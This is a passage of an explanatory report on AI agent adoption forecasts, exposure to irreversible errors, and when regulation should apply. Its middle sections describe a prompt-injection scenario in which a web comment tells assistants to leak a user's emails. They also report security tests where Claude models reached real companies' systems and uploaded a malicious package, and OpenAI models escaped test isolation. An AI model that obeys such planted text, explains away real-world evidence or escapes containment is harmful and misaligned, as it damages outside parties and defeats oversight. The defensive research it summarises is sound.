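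Definitions vary elsewhere too. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) includes facial recognition and autonomous robots among its examples of AI. The CSO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 20.2% of Irish enterprises used some form of AI in 2025. An EU survey in October 2026 found that 42% of small and mid-sized firms used AI, but it also counted "algorithmic management", software that helps managers assign or assess work. Most of the firms using AI called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

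Payment records don't depend on how people interpret survey questions. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which provides company payment cards, and its customers may not resemble businesses in general. Payment records also miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

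None of these figures counts agents separately. The Census question mentions "virtual agents" only as an example, so a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails and a firm whose agent issues refunds both answer yes. The figures work best as a rough upper limit on how many firms use agents, and only if respondents know how their staff use AI.

The Census series also shows that recent growth is a poor guide to the ceiling. Use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 46 weeks to 4 October 2026. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 31% by late August 2027 if its ceiling is 40%, and 34% if its ceiling is 90%. By October 2031, the first curve is at 40% and the second at 75%.

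### How past forecasts did

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the questions:

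| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
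| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet | None yet |

Forecasters underestimated capability and use, but most were right about the wider economy. This is roughly what we would expect if bottlenecks limit the economic effects of what models can do. The evidence is thin because there are few questions and their scales aren't comparable. A 1.7-point miss on use for work tasks left actual use more than 40% above the forecast, so a 62-point miss on a mathematics test isn't necessarily a bigger mistake. Revenue also combines the number of customers with price and how much each customer uses the product.

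A forecasting record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of the "loudest" predictions, had marked only one of five settled forecasts as correct by August. One of the four misses was OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Whether he was wrong depends on what "join the workforce" means. By the end of that year, many programmers were using agents, but most other workers were not. A useful forecast would have specified a group of workers, a kind of task and a minimum frequency of use.

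Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted in 2025 that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Neither deadline has passed. Both predictions could easily come true, because software companies decide whether to add an agent and their customers decide whether to keep using it. The first prediction is more about whether applications will include agents than whether people will use them. The second is hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel other software projects.

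Businesses have also forecast their own use. The Census Bureau asks them whether they expect to use AI within six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares their answers with later results. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, then close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed.

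The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of less than 2 percentage points in predictions of AI use. This is less accurate than it sounds, because only 3% to 5% of firms used AI in late 2023, when an error of 2 points would have been very large. Use rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, so always predicting no change would have given an error of only about 2 points every six months.

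The latest results suggest that businesses may again be underestimating their future use of AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early September, more than 23% were using it.

### The slow and fast positions

Past growth is a poor guide if future agents can remove the obstacles that slow today's agents down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats this as one of the main disagreements about AGI. It describes two positions on how quickly AGI would spread through the economy once it existed.

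People who expect agents to spread quickly argue that very capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, much like the drop-in worker. Competition between companies and between countries would push everyone to adopt them. Partial automation could also speed up further automation, so the decades that electricity took to spread would be no guide to how long agents will take.

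People who predict slow uptake expect approval processes, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure to cause delays however capable the systems are. Workers and voters may also resist, and robots and factories take time to build. On this view, counting sign-ups is misleading because the important measure is how deeply an economy comes to rely on a technology.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to measure adoption or economic change, since the same technology can spread quickly and change the economy slowly. ChatGPT's first 100 million users are evidence of fast adoption, while the small effect of chatbots on Danish workers' pay and hours is evidence of slow economic change. The rest of the disagreement is about whether better systems will need less complementary investment, which Sarma and colleagues think may be hard to settle before such systems exist.

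A company could get some evidence earlier by recording how many hours of set-up each new model needs before it can do the same job with the same access. The fast position becomes much more plausible if that number falls from 200 to 20 over three generations of models, and the slow position becomes much more plausible if it stays near 200 while the models' test scores rise sharply.

AI researchers have tended to expect a long delay between capability and full use. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The exact size of this 69-year gap deserves little weight, since rewording a question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. They have also forecast capability poorly. In December 2024, researchers' median forecast for AI solving an open mathematical problem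 of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

### Indicators worth watching

Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators at once, but most of their examples, such as time horizons and scores on private tests, measure capability. Forecasts of uptake also need indicators of workflow integration and continued use.

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | How it could mislead |
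|---|---|---|
| New connectors | Agents can do more kinds of work, which may raise m | Developers may publish connectors that nobody uses |
| Agents on by default | More people find an agent without looking for one, which may raise p | People may ignore it, as many of Alibaba's staff did |
| Permissions to act without approval | Employers trust agents with more | An administrator may grant broad access that staff rarely need |
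| Repeat use | People find agents worth keeping | A few heavy users may hide the many who left |

Connectors and defaults should give the earliest warning of wider uptake. An early calendar connector, for example, appeared months before major chat products offered the same kind of access. It would help to count connectors that only read information separately from those that can send, delete or pay, because the second kind lets agents do much more consequential work. For defaults, the important details are when the change happens and how many people it affects.

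Repeat use is slower to measure but probably the best guide to the ceiling. The basic Bass model doesn't account for people who stop using a product. Suppose 100 people try an agent each month and half of them give up after a month. After a year, 1,200 people have tried it, but only 650 are still using it. A better measure would count how many of the people who first used an agent in March still give it at least one task a week in June.

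Forecasters need to track reliability alongside these indicators. If companies grant more permissions just after a new model halves the error rate on their own work, better capability is a likely cause. If the error rate has stayed the same, something else has changed, such as how easily mistakes can be undone.

### Three conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens first. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. They are harder to score because nobody can check a forecast whose condition is never met.

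The Bass model gives a rough idea of how capability and integration could affect uptake at different times. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 50 of every 100 office workers would eventually adopt agents of today's quality, and that a capability surge raises this to 80. Suppose also that fast integration raises p from 0.03 to 0.10, and that q stays at 0.38.

| | Adopters after 3 years | Adopters after 10 years |
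|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 8 | 41 |
| Capability surge, slow integration | 12 | 65 |
| Fast integration, little change in capability | 20 | 48 |
| Both | 32 | 77 |

Integration makes more difference to uptake until the seventh year, and capability makes more difference after that. This follows from assuming that capability affects only the ceiling on uptake and integration affects only its speed. To the extent that this assumption is right, a forecaster looking two or three years ahead should watch defaults and permissions most closely, while one looking ten years ahead should care more about what the models can do.

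*If capability surges and integration stays slow*, the number of users should grow only a little faster than it does now, while existing users hand over much longer tasks. The gap in agent use between programmers and other workers would widen, because programmers' agents already have the files and tests they need. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders might see little of the surge, since progress inside AI companies would have few immediate economic effects. If agents spread quickly through offices that had added no connectors or permissions, this forecast would be wrong and the drop-in worker argument would gain support.

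*If integration speeds up while capability barely improves*, the number of people trying agents should jump within weeks of each change in defaults, but many would stop once the novelty wore off. Lasting growth would come mostly from small tasks that are easy to check or undo, and companies would still have people review refunds and other costly decisions. Cancelled projects would probably become more common as companies found that easier access hadn't made agents reliable, and uptake would then level off early.

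*If both happen together*, the number of users and the amount of work each one gives to agents should rise at the same time, and agents should spread into jobs that affect other people's work. This case is the hardest to quantify because p, q and m could all rise during the forecast period. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters made most of their shift to Codex in about a month, but most employers would be slower because they would still have to decide who pays for the agents and who is liable for their mistakes. An early sign would be lawyers and accountants at ordinary firms giving agents hours of work within a month of starting to use them.

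## How does placement change people's exposure to harm?

When lawyers and accountants give agents hours of work, the agents also get more chances to do damage. *Exposure* is the amount of consequential activity that an agent's failure or misuse could affect. Placement strongly influences exposure, because a company that turns an agent on by default can give it millions of users in a day, along with access to their files and accounts.

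A chatbot's mistake is usually just wrong information, which readers can ignore if they notice it. An agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out. If a chatbot wrongly tells an online shop that it owes a customer $80, someone can check before paying, but an agent connected to the payment system may already have sent the money.

### Counting irreversible errors

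A rough way to put a number on exposure is to multiply three things:

irreversible errors = number of actions × share that are irreversible × error rate

Suppose a million people each have an agent take 20 actions a day, 0.8% of those actions are irreversible, and the agent gets 1% of the irreversible ones wrong. Of the 20 million daily actions, 160,000 are irreversible, and 1,600 of those go wrong. The 0.8% is Anthropic's estimate, and the other inputs are invented. The table keeps the 20 actions per user and changes the other inputs.

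| | Users | Irreversible share | Error rate | Irreversible errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million | 0.8% | 1% | 1,600 |
| Better model, ten times the users | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.5% | 8,000 |
| Better model, ten times the users, more tools that send or pay | 10 million | 2% | 0.5% | 20,000 |
| Better model, ten times the users, better undo | 10 million | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4,000 |

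If ten times as many people use the agent and its error rate halves, the total number of errors still rises fivefold. The error rate would have to fall to 0.1% to keep the total at 1,600.

The average user is still safer with the better model, because their agent makes an irreversible error about once every 1,250 days, compared with once every 625 days in the starting case. So a person deciding whether to use the agent and an insurer tracking total errors could reasonably react to the same change in opposite ways. The person harmed may also not be a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed someone else from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and couldn't restore that person's place.

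The formula gives equal weight to a misdirected email and a deleted database. It also gives only an average, so 1,600 errors a day could mean about 1,600 every day, or all of a day's 160,000 irreversible actions going wrong once every hundred days. The second pattern is possible because many agents run on the same model, so one faulty update could affect them all at once.

Placement can change each factor in people's exposure to harm. Making an agent the default increases the number of actions it takes, and adding a connector that can send messages or make payments increases the share of actions that can't be undone. The error rate could rise or fall, because access to the right files reduces mistakes but access to strangers' web pages exposes the agent to attacks.

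### The growing share of tools that act

The broadest evidence on what agents can reach comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of connectors, for servers built to the MCP standard and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, servers that nobody had starred and pages that weren't working servers left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

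The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download counts from NPM and PyPI, two registries where programmers get software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%. Servers that can act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads.

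The number of downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a roughly 175-fold increase, while the share of action tools rose less than two and a half times. If downloads are even a loose guide to use, exposure grew mainly because use increased so much.

Download counts are a loose guide to use. A download records that someone installed a server, which may then run thousands of times or never. The counts also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that people add to a chatbot. Stein suggests that the counts may mostly show what developers are trying out.

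The shares are also based on the assumption that each installation equals one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 15 tools that act and 5 that read. Each download then counts as 15 uses of action tools, even if the person who installed it only has the agent read pages. Some of the rise to 65% could therefore come from the popularity of large browser-control servers, regardless of how people use them.

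The data are more useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar connector appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, four months before Anthropic added calendar access to its chat product and eight months before OpenAI did.

A tool that acts isn't necessarily dangerous. Most of the action tools Stein found support occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration, and the medical ones could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance was the exception, where the number of public servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Even there, the stakes rating applies to the occupation and is a poor guide to a particular action, since a bank's agent might only be correcting a typing error in a report.

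### How many actions can't be undone?

The 0.8% in the example comes from the same February 2026 study that reported how long people let Claude Code work. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, from customers who build their own products on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

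Claude made these judgements from the text surrounding each call, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking most of them. In the cases staff could check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, which the surrounding text wouldn't show.

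People seem to supervise agents less as the work gets harder, which matters for exposure to harm but doesn't show in the averages. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code also approve more actions automatically.

The 0.8% also reflects the kind of work in the sample. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small edits that are easy to reverse. An agent that answers customers all day could have a much higher share. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests in which nothing real happened, which would make the 0.8% too high. Claude looked at each call separately, so it could miss harm that takes several steps. For example, an agent could leak a customer list by reading it in one call and sending a message in the next, even though each call looks ordinary.

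Counting tools instead of calls gives a much larger figure. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes and put 21.5% of them in the least reversible class. Both figures could be right, because agents presumably read and edit far more often than they send or delete.

But people may not agree on what is reversible. Sufi reviewed a selection of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original label, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. With that much disagreement, the 0.8% figure works as an illustration but is too uncertain for a forecast.

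### What each host tool exposes

The same agent can reach different things from a terminal than from a browser, and some of those things are easier to restore. The table's checks for terminals, browsers and business software follow *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compares 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

| Host tool | What the agent can often reach | A mistake that is hard to undo | Typical check |
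|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Files, commands and stored passwords | Deleting a live database | Approval before commands and file edits |
| Code editor | A project's files and tests | A fault that reaches customers before anyone notices | Review of the changed lines |
| Browser | Every account the user is logged in to | A purchase, or a message that someone has read | Approval for logins and payments |
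| Business software | Customer records and internal messages | An email to thousands of customers | Permissions that the employer sets |

A terminal agent can probably do the most damage in a single command, although its changes are often easier to reverse than a browser agent's.

Browser agents also tended to give users less chance to step in. Users of two of the five browser agents in the index, including Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily intervene between assigning a task and getting the result. ChatGPT's agent, by contrast, required approval for sensitive steps such as checkout.

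Agents in business software can start work without anyone giving them a task. An employer sets one up to run when an email arrives or a record changes, and it may then run unattended. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by default, but those with automatic triggers can operate without it. Breeze mostly works within a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm it can do to outsiders.

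Buyers often can't find out how well these agents behave. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics, such as sandboxing (running an agent where it can't affect other systems) and outside testing, for each of the 30 agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 66% of entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat-based agents, a group that includes Claude Code. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests.

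A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because the researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments. Some of the gaps may also have closed since. Still, an employer needs an error rate to estimate exposure to harm before switching on an agent, and most of these products had no published test that could provide one.

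### How a web page can misdirect an agent

While logged in to the user's accounts, a browser agent reads text that strangers wrote. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* why this is risky. An ordinary browser tracks where each part of a page came from and limits what that part can do. For instance, the text of an advert can't press the website's checkout button. But an agent usually receives the page as a screenshot or a long piece of text, in which the advert and the button are next to each other. If the advert contains instructions, the model may follow them, and the agent then acts with the user's authority.

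Suppose the online shop's manager has a browser agent compare prices from several suppliers. On one supplier's page, someone has posted a comment instructing AI assistants to find their user's latest emails and copy them into a form. The agent can do this because it has access to the manager's email, which the commenter lacks. This is prompt injection through a web page instead of a customer's message.

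An agent's access makes it both useful and worth attacking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges this about the agent in its Atlas browser, which works with the same context and data as the user. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Such attacks already appear on the open web, but they are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed cases across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in every 78,000. Some are defensive, placed by site owners to confuse agents or turn them away. One person's agent might go years without encountering a case, but a million agents each reading 20 random pages a day would encounter about 255 cases daily. Real attackers would also choose pages that agents are likely to visit.

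In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable when an agent has full access to banking, email and work systems. Vardanyan, who founded a company that runs a browser agent, recommends specialised tools with limits written in code, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Iqbal's experiment supports that advice. It tested a system that shows the model one page element at a time. Ordinary software then allows only what that element could normally do, and asks for the user's consent before acting on third-party content. Iqbal added attacks to 1,091 real web pages. A conventional design let through 73.1% of the attacks, while the new one let through 12.8%. Those that got through the new design could at most trigger a request for consent. The restrictions disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

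This large reduction comes from changing how the agent connects to the page and doesn't require making the model harder to fool. It depends on users reading the requests, so anyone who approves everything automatically would lose the last layer of protection. The system also treats the website itself as trusted, so it offers no defence against a fraudulent shop.

### Security tests that reached real companies

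In 2026 a misconfigured internet connection led to real intrusions during several security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

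Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations. In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour, during which 15 real systems installed and ran it.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It changed its assessment in September after finding a fourth incident, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to complete the task.

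Internet access and the model both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. When it recreated the conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models with the same access did so about 30% of the time.

Closing the connection may not always be enough. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the two disclosures raised questions about how AI companies secure their tests. The OpenAI case also complicates the integration claim,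 because an employer's permissions limit exposure only as long as the agent can't bypass them, and a more capable model may be better at bypassing them.

The models in these tests were instructed to attack something and ran without the protections against misuse that Anthropic adds to released products, so the number of affected runs can't be used as an error rate for office agents. Not every incident resulted from a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which UK AI Security Institute staff deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

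### Logs, narrow permissions and undo

An agent can be safer inside a good host tool than elsewhere. Business software already controls which records each employee can open, and an employer can apply the same limits to an agent. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern, because a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has obvious risks, while a browser can download a necessary file or a harmful one.

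Logs help people notice mistakes before they multiply. The two organisations that Anthropic reached after its July review hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. Of the 30 agents in the index, 10 gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Stopping an agent also has to work quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

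Undo is the most valuable of these features, because it reduces the irreversible share directly. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully reversing an action:

- Someone has saved the earlier state.
- Whoever is responsible for the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen or acted on the change.

An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions, but an email fails the last one once a customer has read it, no matter how good the backup is.

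Restoring a backup can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, putting back the saved copy erased any work a colleague had done after the agent's edit. A more careful method compared the versions and kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs. When the changes overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved instead of overwriting someone's work.

A host tool can also restrict an agent based on its earlier actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from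 writing would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 runs without attacks, the rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

Nine extra requests is a very small burden for catching 11 more attacks. However, all 11 catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replaying them also can't show whether a busy employee would have refused the request.

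Few developers of agents seem to have worked on ways to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found a way to reverse an agent's decisions or their effects in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for reversing effects on the outside world, such as a payment, were even rarer.

Until it becomes easier to undo an agent's actions, a company can place the agent widely but give it narrow permissions. Suppose that 10 million people get the better model from the table, but for 9 million of them it can only read and prepare drafts. If drafts do no irreversible harm, only the other million people's agents make irreversible errors, at a total of 800 a day. That is half as many as in the starting case, although ten times as many people have the agent. The 9 million would have to send every email and approve every payment themselves.

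## When should regulation take effect, and what should trigger it?

Some companies will limit their agents' permissions voluntarily. A legislature that wants every company to do so has to decide whether the requirement should take effect on a set date, after a certain test result, or at a certain number of users.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, explained in 1980 why regulation is hard to time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. He didn't think it was insurmountable and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence.

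### An agent that arrives in an update

An agent inside an office program can reach every customer overnight, which leaves little time to act on a problem before it becomes hard to reverse. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and most of its rules for high-risk uses will apply from December 2027, more than six years later. In the Bass model's starting case, 44% of eventual adopters have adopted a product after six years. If turning an agent on by default raises p from 0.03 to 0.10, 78% have.

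But updates also make agents easier to steer than most technologies. A developer can withdraw a feature or add an approval step in a day, and can release an agent in stages to learn from the first users. The work that people have arranged around the agent is much harder to change. A shop that has dissolved its refunds team can't switch the agent off without finding another way to handle refunds. Agents probably become entrenched when organizations rearrange work around them like this, which may happen years after the first sign-ups. Regulators could therefore still have time to act after an agent has spread widely.

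*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. Regulators can keep rules flexible enough to change quickly, or researchers can try to predict early how a technology might develop with and without regulation. The second depends on forecasts of uptake, which have a mixed record.

### Rules that come too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI, calling it the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

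Bengio and colleagues connect the timing of regulation to the speed of deployment. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. Experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules designed for rapid deployment may be premature and that rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak. They advise planning for several scenarios but don't recommend particular policies.

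Coding and medicine differ so much that a single starting date for all AI regulation would probably be too late for one and too early for the other. A premature rule can also miss the problem that emerges later. If a legislature had required a warning under every chatbot answer in 2023, companies might still be complying, but the warning would do nothing about an agent that issues refunds at night, when nobody is reading its answers.

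### Triggers based on capability

A *capability trigger* makes a rule apply when a model can do certain things. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews a book by Maas, who prefers capability triggers to bans on particular AI techniques because many techniques are dual-use or don't correspond neatly to identifiable harms.

The simplest capability trigger is a computing threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers know this number before release, so regulators don't have to wait for users. But the same amount of computation buys more capability each year. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient annually, with anything from two to six times being plausible. After three years at the central rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with

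1 / 3³ = 1/27

of the computation. The range runs from 1/8 to 1/216. Unless somebody lowers the threshold, equally capable models will drop out of the rule. Developers also increasingly improve models after their initial training, or let them compute for longer when answering, which a threshold based on initial training would miss.

Tests measure capability more directly, but models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Tests also can't cover every connector customers later add.

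If integration is fast, a capability trigger would apply before anyone uses the model, but a model just below the threshold could reach millions of people through a popular program without any extra duties. If integration is slow, developers might carry out expensive checks for years while hardly anyone uses their agents. Only a few companies would pay for these checks, but regulators would have little evidence about whether they address the right problems.

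Several developers already use *if-then commitments*, which specify a safeguard they will add if a model reaches a certain capability. Legislators could write rules in the same form. They would agree on the rules while change is easy, and the rules would take effect only when a test shows they are needed. Legislators would then have less need to choose the right date, but only if the test works.

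### Triggers based on deployment

A *deployment trigger* depends on how people use an agent. Suppose a rule applies once an agent reaches 10 million users, and its developer then has six months to comply. A new default could take the agent past that number almost at once. At 8,000 irreversible errors a day, the rate in the earlier example of a better model with ten times the users, the agent would make nearly 1.5 million before the developer had to comply.

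Slow integration doesn't remove this problem. If use instead grew steadily to 10 million over five years, agents would make about 7.3 million irreversible errors before use reached the threshold. But regulators would have years to notice the errors and change the rule, rather than the months they would have after a sudden default. A better trigger for fast integration would be the decision to turn an agent on for many people, with a duty to complete checks before doing so.

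A second version of the rule applies when an agent gets permission to send messages, delete data or make payments. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) supports this approach, observing that risks often arise as agents gain new ways to act, which may have little to do with their original purpose. The rule would cover a small company's payment agent from its first day. Regulators could study the first few cases closely if integration is slow, but if it is fast, thousands of companies might grant such permissions in the same month, and no regulator could inspect them all. In either case, counting new connectors that let agents act would give regulators some warning.

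Companies could try to avoid a permission trigger by having the agent prepare each payment and an employee click "approve" without checking it. A rule would therefore need to define meaningful review, which is difficult when checking takes as long as doing the work.

Legislators can also base the trigger on the sector or use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit among the high-risk uses. Such a rule applies from the first use, which is sensible where one bad decision can seriously hurt somebody. If integration is fast, people may start using a general-purpose agent in these areas before their employer has considered the rule, for instance when a recruiter asks the agent in her email program to rank applicants. If integration is slow, the rule is ready in time but might discourage small trials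 that would have produced useful evidence. An agent that issues refunds for a shop probably falls outside the high-risk list, however much money it moves.

### Harm that doesn't wait for users

Deployment speed and user counts matter less when one person can do great damage. A criminal with a capable agent could attack many organisations even if nobody else had adopted it. Laboratories can also cause harm before they release a model, as the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed. A rule that took effect only at a million users would not have covered those cases.

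Capability is the best trigger for rules on such harm, and those rules should include duties that start during development, such as isolating test machines and reporting escapes. Developer size is a poor substitute. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that laws restricted to large developers may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or deploy.

### The EU timetable

The AI Act uses both kinds of trigger, regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The dates below come from *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

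| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on AI that creates non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
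| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

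One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. The Commission had requested these in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time.

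If the time horizons METR measures for AI agents kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay. But the delay would expose far fewer people if employers were slow to use the added capability for recruitment or credit decisions.

None of the dates is specific to agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents' risks, including *least privilege* (giving an agent only the access it needs) and making agents traceable and easy to interrupt. These principles aren't law, but they fit a permission trigger well. The document also reports that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become barriers to adoption, so a good rule could conceivably speed uptake by giving buyers more confidence.

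### Does the AI Act cover laboratory tests?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, investigate their developers and fine them up to 3% of annual sales. The office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size might be able to oversee a few leading developers, but not every company that lets an agent make payments.

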